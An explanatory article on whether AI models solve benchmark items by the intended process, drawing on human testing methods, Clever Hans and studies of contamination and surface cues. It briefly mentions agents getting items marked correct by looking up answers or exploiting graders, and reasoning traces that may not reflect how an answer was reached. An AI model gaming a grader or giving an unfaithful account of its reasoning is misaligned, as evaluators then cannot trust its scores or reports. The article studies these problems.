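# Response-process evidence: do AI models solve benchmark items the intended way?

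## Why is a correct answer not enough?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The score is usually the share of items the system answers correctly. Response-process evidence is evidence about what the system did between receiving an item and answering it. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea for human exams, and researchers now apply it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

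Three pupils take a multiple-choice test on adding fractions. One item is 2/5 plus 1/2, with the options 3/7, 1/5, 3/5 and 9/10. The first pupil rewrites the fractions as 4/10 and 5/10, adds them and picks 9/10. The second saw the same question on a worksheet last week and remembers the answer. The third cannot add fractions, but has noticed that the right option on this teacher's tests is often the longest, and picks 9/10 because it is the only option with a two-digit number. All three earn one mark, so the teacher cannot tell from the marks which of them will be able to add 3/8 and 1/3.

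Most AI benchmarks record little about how a model reached its answer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that 81.3% of them scored at least some answers by exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored key, and 40.7% used only this method. Only 53.4% of the articles reviewed gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability.

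### What a score is supposed to mean

A test's construct is the skill or ability it is meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a construct as an unobservable trait that testers have to infer from answers, and criticises benchmark documentation that leaves the construct implicit. For the fraction item, the construct is adding fractions with different denominators. The intended process is the kind of solution the item's makers had in mind. There may be several, since a pupil who converts to decimals and adds 0.4 to 0.5 is also adding fractions. A shortcut is a route to the correct answer that bypasses the skill, such as choosing the longest option. The AI counterpart of the remembered worksheet is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in the text a model learned from.

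Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. This definition comes from *Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The *Standards* is the usual reference on the subject and is published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The chapter rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect because one test can have several uses, and each needs its own support. For example, a school might use the same mathematics test to place pupils in courses and to award diplomas. Each interpretation of a benchmark score also needs its own support. A high score on a set of competition problems might support the claim that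 a model answers problems of that type correctly without supporting the claim that it can reason mathematically.

The chapter sets out five sources of validity evidence: the content of the test (whether the items cover the construct), response processes, internal structure (whether the items relate to one another as the theory predicts), relations to other variables (such as later grades), and the consequences of testing.

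*Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (Ercikan and Pellegrino, 2017) defines response processes as the thoughts, strategies, approaches and behaviours of examinees as they read a task and work out a solution. Testers study these processes because many interpretations of scores assume that test takers used a particular one. The example in the *Standards* is a test of mathematical reasoning, whose scores can be interpreted as intended only if test takers reason about the material instead of applying a standard procedure that happens to fit the items on that test. In the same book, Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy similarly count recognising words and using syntax as appropriate processes for a reading test, but not relying on prior knowledge or surface cues. A child who already knows a lot about volcanoes, for example, may answer every question on a volcano passage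 without reading it.

Evidence about process can come from asking test takers to think aloud, or from successive drafts of an essay, eye movements and response times. It also covers how markers judge the answers. If markers are supposed to assess an essay's content but respond to neat handwriting, their marks no longer support the intended interpretation.

According to the *Standards*, a test sometimes needs no response-process evidence. If several routes lead to a solution and the construct concerns only whether the test taker solved the problem, process may have no place in the validity argument. Ercikan and Pellegrino, by contrast, hold that other kinds of evidence have questionable value without support from response processes. The position in the *Standards* seems easier to defend, since a correct sum is equally useful whichever sound method produced it. But it exempts fewer benchmarks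 than it might appear to, because labels such as "reasoning", "understanding" and "planning" are claims about process. Even a claim only about solving problems normally extends to problems that are not on the test, and a remembered answer is not evidence that a model can solve those.

The idea entered the *Standards* slowly. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, found no response-process category in the editions of 1954, 1966 and 1974. The 1985 edition mentioned individual response processes as part of the evidence on constructs, and the 1999 edition made them a separate source of validity evidence. Part of the groundwork came from Susan Embretson, who in 1983 introduced the term construct representation for the processes, strategies and knowledge that people apply directly in solving items. To study it, researchers vary item features that should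 make a particular process harder and check whether performance changes as the theory predicts. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, describe quantitative reasoning items that people solve mainly by using information in the wrong answer options. Scores on such items would not support claims about general reasoning.

The other psychologist, Samuel Messick, divided validity into six aspects in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). One of them, the substantive aspect, requires a theory of the processes behind the responses and empirical evidence that respondents engage in those processes. An expert's opinion that an item calls for reasoning is not such evidence. A review that Padilla and Benítez cited found evidence on response processes in only 1.8% of papers on validity.

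Messick also described two ways irrelevant features of a test distort scores. Construct-irrelevant easiness, which comes from stray clues or familiar material, makes scores too high. Construct-irrelevant difficulty, such as heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge, makes them too low. The table compares answer and process to show where each error arises. Its examples use the fraction item. In the bottom row, the item has no options, so the pupil has to write the answer.

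| | Intended process | Some other process |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The pupil converts to tenths, adds and picks 9/10. The mark reflects the skill. | The pupil remembers 9/10 or picks the longest option. The mark overstates the skill. |
| Wrong answer | The pupil adds correctly and writes 0.9, but the scoring program accepts only "9/10". The lost mark understates the skill. | The pupil adds tops and bottoms and writes 3/7. The lost mark reflects a missing skill. |

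Overstatement and understatement can cancel out, so a total score may be about right while many of the marks behind it are wrong. The table also classifies only what a test taker did on one occasion, and a pupil who took a shortcut may well be able to add fractions when no shortcut is available.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten gave daily exhibitions in a Berlin courtyard of a horse named Hans, who answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped 9 and then 10, for 9/10. He also appeared to read, spell, tell the time and name the notes of a chord, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Some observers believed he could think, others credited an exceptional memory, and others suspected secret signals from his master.

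*Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that settled the matter. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the totals. When shown numerals on cards, he was right 8% of the time if nobody present knew the answer and 98% of the time if the questioner did. Memory didn't explain his success either. When someone told him a number or a day of the week while the questioner was away, he gave it back correctly in only 2 of 10 trials.

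This proved that Hans was not calculating, but not what he was doing instead. Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 6% right in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% in the 56 trials in which he could. Pfungst then watched the questioners closely and found the cue. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Questioners made both movements involuntarily. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by controlling his own movements. When he suppressed them, Hans failed, and when he made them on purpose, Pfungst could get whatever answer he liked.

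Von Osten at first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials with them nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans got 72% of those 39 trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which nearly misled everybody into thinking the horse did not need to see anyone.

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, uses "Clever Hans effect" for cases in which a model does well by exploiting features that are irrelevant to the task but correlate with the right answer. It cites Liu and colleagues, who identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments of recordings alone. Because those segments contained no speech, something other than the speakers' words must have separated patients from healthy speakers. As with Hans, a score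 can be misleading even if no one cheated.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model can't watch its questioner as a horse can, but it can use other cues and has a much larger memory. Looking for those cues requires a rough idea of how the model works. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given tokens x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), for every token that could come next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each pass transforms the input through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers computed along the way are called activations.

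Given the fraction item, a model might output "9/10" immediately, with all the computation in its activations and none of it visible in the output. Or it might first write that 2/5 is 4/10 and 1/2 is 5/10. Text like this before the answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, often by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long trace before it answers. The trace can help produce the answer, because every token in it becomes input to later forward passes. A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually determined the answer. Faithfulness needs testing, because a model could write the same two conversions even when it would have given the memorised answer anyway.

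Exams designed for people may also be less informative when given to models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand concepts in characteristic ways, and that it is a valid test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings are like ours. Whether models must also solve items as people do is a separate dispute. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies the *Standards*' five sources of validity evidence to language models. For response processes, Lin asks whether the mechanisms that generate the output match those assumed by the score interpretation. Some mismatches have no close human parallel. For example, a model may favour a multiple-choice option because of how it weights tokens in certain positions, regardless of the option's content. Lin describes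 an experiment in which Oh and Demberg reversed many of the models' moral preferences in dilemmas by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Agents and large language model (LLM) judges also come up often in this research. An agent is a language model that software connects to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input, often over hundreds of rounds. An LLM judge is a language model that labels or grades another model's output. *Measuring what Matters* found LLM judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed. The point about handwriting applies to these judges too, because a judge that rewards confident prose when it should assess correctness adds its own error.

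### Where process evidence comes from

Researchers have several ways of finding out how a model reached an answer, and each gives them a view of something different.

- Reading a reasoning trace shows what the model wrote on the way to its answer.
- Step grading shows whether each written step is correct and follows from the steps before it; the grader may be a person, an LLM judge or a process reward model, which is a model trained for this purpose.
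- Strategy classification sorts large numbers of traces by method, for instance common denominators, decimals or elimination of options, and shows how often each method occurs.
- Asking a model to state the rule behind a puzzle lets researchers compare that rule with the one the puzzle's maker intended.
- Altering an item, by changing its numbers, its wording or the order of its options, shows which features the answer depends on, much as the blinders did with Hans.
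- An agent log, the record of an agent's instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and grading on a task, shows what the agent did, including whether it opened a file that contained the answers.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, shows whether a given piece of information, such as the common denominator, can be read from them.
- Changing the activations during a forward pass shows whether the answer depends on them. This is the nearest equivalent to what Pfungst did when he took control of his own head movements.

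## How do test makers study the thinking of human test takers?

The human method closest to reading a model's reasoning trace is the think-aloud interview, in which a person works on test items and says whatever comes to mind. The artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver and asked people to think aloud while solving the same problems. As Leighton (2017) recounts in *Collecting and Analyzing Verbal Response Process Data*, people described methods similar to the program's. This supported the idea that researchers could study thinking through speech.

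### The think-aloud interview

Before the first interview, researchers write down the process they expect test takers to use. In Leighton's example item, Molly is making cupcakes for a school picnic. Her recipe takes 2½ cups of cocoa to serve 4 people, and test takers choose whether she needs 10, 15, 24 or 37.5 cups for 60 children. The expected process has five parts: identify the problem, identify what is known, make a plan, carry it out and check the answer. Without such a list, researchers could find signs of good problem solving in almost any transcript. The list can allow for several routes to the answer. In *Evaluating the Consistency of Verbal Reports and the Use of Cognitive Models* (Wang, 2011), two professional test developers separately drew flowcharts for 15 mathematics items. Each developer drew two per item, one for a student of moderate ability and one for a student of high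 ability, for a total of 60 flowcharts.

Participants should resemble the people who will take the test, including in ability, and the items should be moderately difficult for them. Samples are usually small because the interviews are one-to-one and the transcripts take a long time to analyse.

The interviewer reads out neutral instructions, which in Wang's script tell students to say everything they think from first seeing the question until they answer, as if alone in the room, without planning or explaining their words. After a practice problem (24 × 36), the interviewer says almost nothing. Leighton allows a reminder to keep talking if a student is silent for more than 10 seconds, but essentially no other prompt. A question such as "Why did you divide?" would invite the student to come up with a theory about their own thinking, and might change what they do next.

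A concurrent report is what a student says while working. A retrospective report is what the student says after answering, and Leighton treats it as secondary evidence. A student who says afterwards that they set up an equation and solved for the unknown is summarising what they think they did, and they may be wrong.

Researchers then transcribe the recording and divide it into segments. At least two trained raters compare the transcript with the expected process, for instance by scoring each of the five parts 0 for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. A student who says "sixty divided by four is fifteen" and picks 15 cups has started on a good plan and stopped halfway. Reports that fit the expected process support the intended interpretation of the scores. Otherwise, the researchers have to revise their account of the process, and perhaps the item. In a study of architectural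 design problems that Kane and Mislevy describe, 71% of the coded verbalisations fitted the skills the researchers had listed. The researchers counted this as support, although more than a quarter did not fit.

### Agreement between coders

Transcripts are open to interpretation, so researchers check whether two coders working separately give the same labels. Simple percentage agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders sort 200 reports into "direct", for students who worked out the answer, and "elimination", for students who ruled out options. If both coders label most reports "direct", they will agree on many of them by chance.

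| | Coder B: direct | Coder B: elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: direct | 145 | 15 |
| Coder A: elimination | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 reports, or 85%. But each coder labels 80% of the reports "direct", so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random in those proportions. Both would choose "direct" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the reports and "elimination" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, giving an expected agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieve:

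κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement about elimination, since the coders agreed on only 25 of the 55 reports in which at least one of them saw it. If each coder had applied each label to half the reports, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

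Wang's two raters reached agreement of 0.81 on three training interviews and 1.0 after discussing their disagreements. The 0.81 is more informative, because raters who have discussed the same transcripts are no longer independent. High agreement also shows only that the raters read the transcripts alike, not that the students described their thinking accurately.

### Cognitive labs

Testers also run cognitive labs. Leighton and Lehman (2020), in *Digital Module 12*, distinguish these labs, which measure comprehension, from think-aloud interviews, which measure problem solving. In a cognitive lab, the interviewer may ask people to expand on an idea, explain it or speculate, either during the task or afterwards. For example, Leighton and a colleague asked schoolchildren and university students whether they had heard of the ozone hole and what they knew about it. People answer such questions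 mostly from long-term memory, so the task can be almost any difficulty. With the cupcake item, a cognitive lab might show that a pupil misread "serve 4 people" as 4 cupcakes, but it would be weaker evidence of how the pupil did the calculation.

Arieli-Attali, Katz and Cayton-Hodges (2023) use the terms differently in *The Many Faces of Cognitive Labs in Educational Measurement*, applying "cognitive lab" to four techniques, including the think-aloud session. But they agree with Leighton's main point that only uninterrupted thinking aloud can trace authentic thought processes, and only to a certain extent.

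An interviewer's questions can also distort what people report about their understanding. Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, found signs that people tend to affirm an interpretation when the interviewer asks about it directly. Respondents who were not asked directly volunteered alternative interpretations over four times more often than those who were.

### When can testers trust a verbal report?

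In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people generally can't report accurately how they reached a response, and instead offer their own theories about it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that accuracy depends on how researchers obtain the report. Leighton describes one of their examples, in which an earlier study had found that the rules people stated for sorting cards did not match how they sorted them. Other researchers repeated the study and found that participants had misunderstood the rules as the original study defined them. Once the researchers clarified the rules, participants correctly described the rule behind their sorting in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

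Ericsson and Simon's theory is about working memory, which holds the information a person is currently attending to. Someone solving a problem step by step already has each step in working memory, so saying the steps aloud should slow the work without changing how it is done. Thinking aloud needs items of moderate difficulty, because a practised adult who sees 7 × 8 thinks of 56 without any intermediate steps to describe, and a person struggling with a very hard problem may stop talking when it takes up all of their working memory. Ericsson and Simon say retrospective reports are reliable only if the task took between half a second and 10 seconds and the report follows immediately, but most exam questions take longer than that.

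The two main threats are reactivity, in which speaking changes the thinking, and non-veridicality, in which the report omits or invents steps.

The evidence suggests that asking people to report their thinking has little effect on their performance. In 1990 Stephen Norris had students report their thinking in one of four ways during a critical-thinking test, compared them with a group who took it silently, and found no effect on performance. *The Effects of Cognitive Ability, Motivation and Perception of Interview* (Lutsyk, 2019) reports that Fox, Ericsson and Best also found that thinking aloud did not affect people's accuracy if they had enough time. However, most of the studies behind Ericsson and Simon's theory used laboratory tasks, where little depended on the answer.

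Non-veridicality is harder to test because nobody has an independent record of what students actually thought. Comparing a student's concurrent and retrospective reports is a partial check. On the first item in Wang's study, the raters put both reports in the same category for 42 of 69 students, but for 18 of them that category was "no model", meaning that neither report fitted any flowchart. Only 24 students, about a third, gave two reports that fitted the same flowchart. Some of the mismatches may be minor, since the two developers' flowcharts could overlap. But even when a match required only the same ability level, the two reports matched on just 7 of the 15 items on average. A student whose reports matched perfectly could also have given the same mistaken account twice.

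### The interviewer and the classroom

In 2013, Leighton tested whether the interviewer's apparent expertise matters. Wang's thesis, from the same project, describes the set-up. Seventy-one Grade 12 students solved 15 multiple-choice items from Alberta's Diploma Examination in mathematics: five easy, five moderate and five difficult. The interviewers described themselves as experts in mathematics to some students and as non-experts to others, and told the rest nothing about their expertise. The instructions were otherwise identical.

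According to Lutsyk, students answered less accurately and described different processes in their retrospective reports when the interviewer claimed expertise, though Leighton measured no change in nervousness. Items that were too easy or too hard also made the reports less consistent. Wang found that the interviewer's claimed expertise had no effect on how well students' two reports matched. These results are compatible, since a student can do worse in front of an expert and still describe the same method twice. Norris's reassuring result may not extend to high-stakes tests, because his items did not come from one. Lutsyk's own study of 66 undergraduates also found that accuracy was related to how comfortable they felt in the interview and to their attitudes towards mistakes, but the study was correlational and can't show cause and effect.

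In *Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem-Solving Measure through Whole-Class Think Alouds*, Bostic, Sondergeld and colleagues (2021) used a more familiar setting, the pupils' own classroom. Third-grade pupils solved word problems in pairs and talked to each other while the teacher and two researchers walked around taking notes. The researchers compared 32 of these pupils with 12 from the same district who had done one-to-one interviews a year earlier.

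| | One-to-one | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Less difficult items: correct | 34% | 44% |
| Less difficult items: workable strategy | 59% | 57% |
| Average items: correct | 8% | 10% |
| Average items: workable strategy | 50% | 63% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Pupils in one-to-one interviews needed about one reminder per task to keep talking, while in class the researchers typically reminded only one pair per session. One boy in a one-to-one interview said he felt weird "because I'm not talking to anyone".

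With only 12 pupils in one group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Pairs also help each other, so their conversation may not show how either child would solve the problem alone. The strategy figures are still useful. In the one-to-one interviews, half the pupils had a workable strategy for the average items but only 8% got them right, so a teacher who saw only the marks would have missed much of what the pupils could do.

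### Reading questions without the passage

An interview can show that students use the intended process, but not that an item requires it. To test whether an item does, researchers can take away something the process needs. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave college undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Their scores correlated with their verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard with the passages tended to be hard without them. The researchers concluded that the task substantially measured factors unrelated to reading comprehension. In a follow-up on a revised version of the test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999), students again scored much better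 than chance, and the researchers judged more than 60% of the items flawed.

Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin disputed the original conclusion, and Katz's group defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995). The basic observation, that people can answer some questions without the passage, was less controversial. Powers and Wilson accepted that this happens even on carefully constructed tests in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Educational Testing Service, 1993). It is less clear what this implies about normal exams. A student who could guess an answer from the options may still read the passage when it is there, and good readers may be better at inferring the passage's content from the questions.

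The College Board, which owns the SAT, later studied students' thinking directly on a redesigned version of the test. *The Complex Thinking Required by Select SAT Items* (College Board and HumRRO, 2020) analyses 99 interviews in which high-school students thought aloud as they answered. One type of item asks which quotation from a passage best supports an answer, usually the answer to the previous question. College Board experts listed the behaviours this required: understanding the relevant parts of the passage, drawing a reasonable inference for the preceding question if there was one, and using the passage to choose the quotation. They then counted the students who answered correctly without showing every behaviour, since a large number would suggest a shortcut.

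Across the six items of this type, students gave 87 correct answers and showed all the required behaviours in 80 of them. This is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it looks, because for the five paired items the 87 includes only students who got both questions right. Students chose the right quotation 116 times, so 36 of those choices (31%) came without all the required behaviours. On one item, 16 of 30 students found the right quotation, but only 6 of them also got the paired question right. Other reasons for caution are that the College Board's own staff wrote the list and coded the transcripts, the students had higher scores than typical test takers, and having to talk may have made them read more carefully than they would in an exam.

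### Response times, eye movements and keystrokes

Some records, such as response times, don't depend on what people say. Padilla and Benítez describe a Massachusetts test for adult learners whose developers used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading, not trying or running out of time, and largely ruled out all three. Researchers can also use response times to test a theory of the steps people take to solve a problem. Robert Sternberg, for example, modelled how long people took to solve analogy problems as a function of four steps, including encoding the terms and inferring the relation between them.

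Eye-tracking shows where a person looks, so it could show whether a student returned to a passage before answering. Keystroke and click records show the order of actions, including deletions and returns to earlier pages. But all this evidence is ambiguous. A long pause might mean careful thought, slow reading or distraction, and a student who keeps going back may be confused by the software rather than the question.

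Zumbo, Maddox and Care, in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, complain that the field has no widely accepted definition of a response process. Researchers tend to define it by the data they collect, such as keystrokes and times from log files or spoken reports from interviews. Zumbo and his co-authors distinguish the process, which nobody observes, from process data, which are only traces of it. They argue that testers have to validate process data just as they validate scores. Response times, for instance, may vary with disability or neurodiversity, so the same delay may not mean the same thing for two people. Their complaint about definitions seems justified, since even Ercikan and Pellegrino's definition combines behaviours, which researchers can record, with thoughts and strategies, which they have to infer.

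### From spoken reports to reasoning traces

A model's reasoning trace resembles the transcript of a concurrent report, and much of the procedure for analysing such transcripts also applies to traces. Researchers can write down the expected process before reading any traces, and can calculate kappa for LLM judges as well as for people. The prompt needs to be worded as carefully as an interviewer's script, because asking for a justification can elicit one instead of an account of how the answer was reached. Traces are much easier to collect than interviews, although researchers have compared 1,346 human think-aloud traces with model traces.

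Ericsson and Simon's argument for trusting people's verbal reports depends on how human working memory operates, so it gives no reason to expect that a model's text describes the computation in its activations. People can't report automatic steps either, but testers know roughly when to expect such steps, because they occur on easy and familiar tasks. What people find easy is a poor guide to what a model can do without writing anything down.

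Reactivity also works differently for AI models. Students normally take exams in silence, so a think-aloud study is useful only if talking doesn't change their thinking much. A reasoning model normally writes a trace, and if the benchmark score comes from such a run, the trace is part of the process that produced the score. If the score comes from immediate answers, a researcher who later asks for a trace is studying a different process, which may also produce different answers.

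Asking a model after the fact how it solved an item is closer to taking a retrospective report. The model writes a new explanation based on the text in its context, and may describe the standard textbook method even if it used a different one. Nisbett and Wilson's objection to human reports also applies to these explanations, and researchers cannot answer it by asking the model sooner, as Ericsson and Simon could with people.

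## When do correct answers come from memory or shortcuts?

The SAT researchers removed the passage to find out which reading questions required it. Researchers can test AI models in a similar way, by removing or changing part of an item and checking whether the model still answers correctly. This method doesn't rely on what a model writes about its own thinking.

The table shows four ways a model can get an item right without using the intended process. The example is the fraction item, 2/5 plus 1/2, with the options 3/7, 1/5, 3/5 and 9/10.

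| Route | On the fraction item | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | The model saw this item and its answer in training. | Show only the start of the item. |
| Memorised solution pattern | The model saw thousands of similar sums and repeats the usual steps. | Change the item's familiar features but not the work it requires. |
| Surface cue | 9/10 is the longest option. | Remove something the intended process needs, such as the question or an image. |
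| Elimination | The sum must be well above 1/2, and only 9/10 is. | Remove the options, or replace some of them. |

Agents can also get an item marked correct by looking up the answer or exploiting the grader. A model can solve a grid puzzle with a rule the puzzle's maker did not intend.

### Memorised answers

Many benchmarks are on public web pages, so contamination is hard to avoid. Lin counts close paraphrases of the items as contamination too.

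Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. A related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original problem, which is to count the values of n for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama instead made up a question about divisors.

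Skill at predicting how problems continue, which might come with being good at mathematics, can't explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH-500. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the model completed none of them exactly and answered 2% correctly.

The truncated-problem test shows that a model has memorised an item, but not that it relies on that memory when it sees the whole item. Wu and colleagues found indirect evidence that it does. When they trained Qwen further with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. Qwen's continuations of truncated problems also included coherent working, so a memorised answer can come with a solution that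 looks freshly worked out.

There is similar evidence for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) withheld the code and asked models to name a file that needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. Some issues mention the file, but with issues containing file paths or import statements excluded, o3 still scored 70%, compared with 50% on mostly newer issues from the same projects and 47% on issues from other popular projects. Knowing a project well can often be enough to guess the file, but it should also help with the project's newer issues. The 20-point gap therefore suggests that o3 remembered particular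 benchmark items, although the newer issues may also have been harder.

Later models memorised some of these items too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some items. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the item's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace, the model recalled that this parameter was added in a later version of the software. This is stronger evidence than the ability to recite a fix, because the model recalled the detail while solving the item.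 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

However, systems can fail to fix a bug even when they have seen the fix. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 bugs that leading systems consistently failed to fix, although the study classed the fixes as seen. In 16 of these cases, the systems failed to find the faulty code. When the study filtered SWE-bench Verified from 500 items to 174, one leading system's success rate fell only from 78.8% to 74.7%, so contamination can be widespread without accounting for most of a score.

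### Memorised solution patterns

A model that has never seen a test item may still have seen many like it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contamination with test items from task contamination, in which the training data include the benchmark's practice examples. A model that has seen only three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only a familiar routine to solve the next one.

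Learning routines is a normal part of education, so answering with a learned routine is a flaw only under some interpretations of the score. It is a flaw if the score is supposed to show reasoning about unfamiliar problems, as with the mathematical reasoning test in the *Standards*.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much coding agents depend on familiar features of SWE-bench Verified. They first revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, and human experts checked whether the model gave details it had not yet been shown. Every model showed some evidence of recall on more than 65% of the items. The researchers then disguised the items by rewording the issue, renaming the project's files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part near the bug without changing what it did. For instance, `QuerySet`, a familiar name in the web framework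 Django, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same.

GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. Agents also took many more actions, over 80% of them spent exploring the code. On one Django item, an agent submitted the same fix in both versions but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

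The disguise might have made the items harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to 110 items created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This control is useful but weak, because the model solved only 19 items and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five items.

Models still solved most of the disguised problems that they had solved in their original form. Some of the advantage they lost was legitimate expertise, since a developer who knows Django also finds bugs in it faster. The original scores are reasonable evidence that a model can fix bugs in well-known projects, but they overstate how well it would do with code it has never seen.

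### Surface cues

Researchers noticed surface cues in language benchmarks well before today's chatbots. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis could answer about 67% of one major dataset correctly, compared with about a third by chance. Words such as "nobody" often signaled a contradiction. A year later, Tom McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to catch models that assumed a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Models that did well on the usual benchmark failed badly on such cases.

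Some benchmark items contain their own answers. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 fixes that an agent produced for SWE-bench. The analysis found that the issue text contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases.

Researchers can test whether models rely on cues in medical image questions by removing the image and leaving everything else intact. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5 used a shortcut, because a detailed case description may be enough for a diagnosis. But GPT-5 also got 37.7% right without the image on a selected set of 175 NEJM questions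 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without it, where chance would give 20%. GPT-4o got only 3.4% of these right, because it often refused to answer.

The effect persists in newer models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. If a model normally scores 50% on a four-option benchmark, random guessing would score about 25%, or half its original accuracy.

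Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model never saw the X-rays, the questions and options must contain patterns that predict the answers. A model trained to exploit these patterns could do so, but the result doesn't show that the image models did.

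A model's score without the image can also depend on how researchers word the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. In the second case, models often described an image that did not exist and reasoned from the description. A test that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how many items a model can answer without the image.

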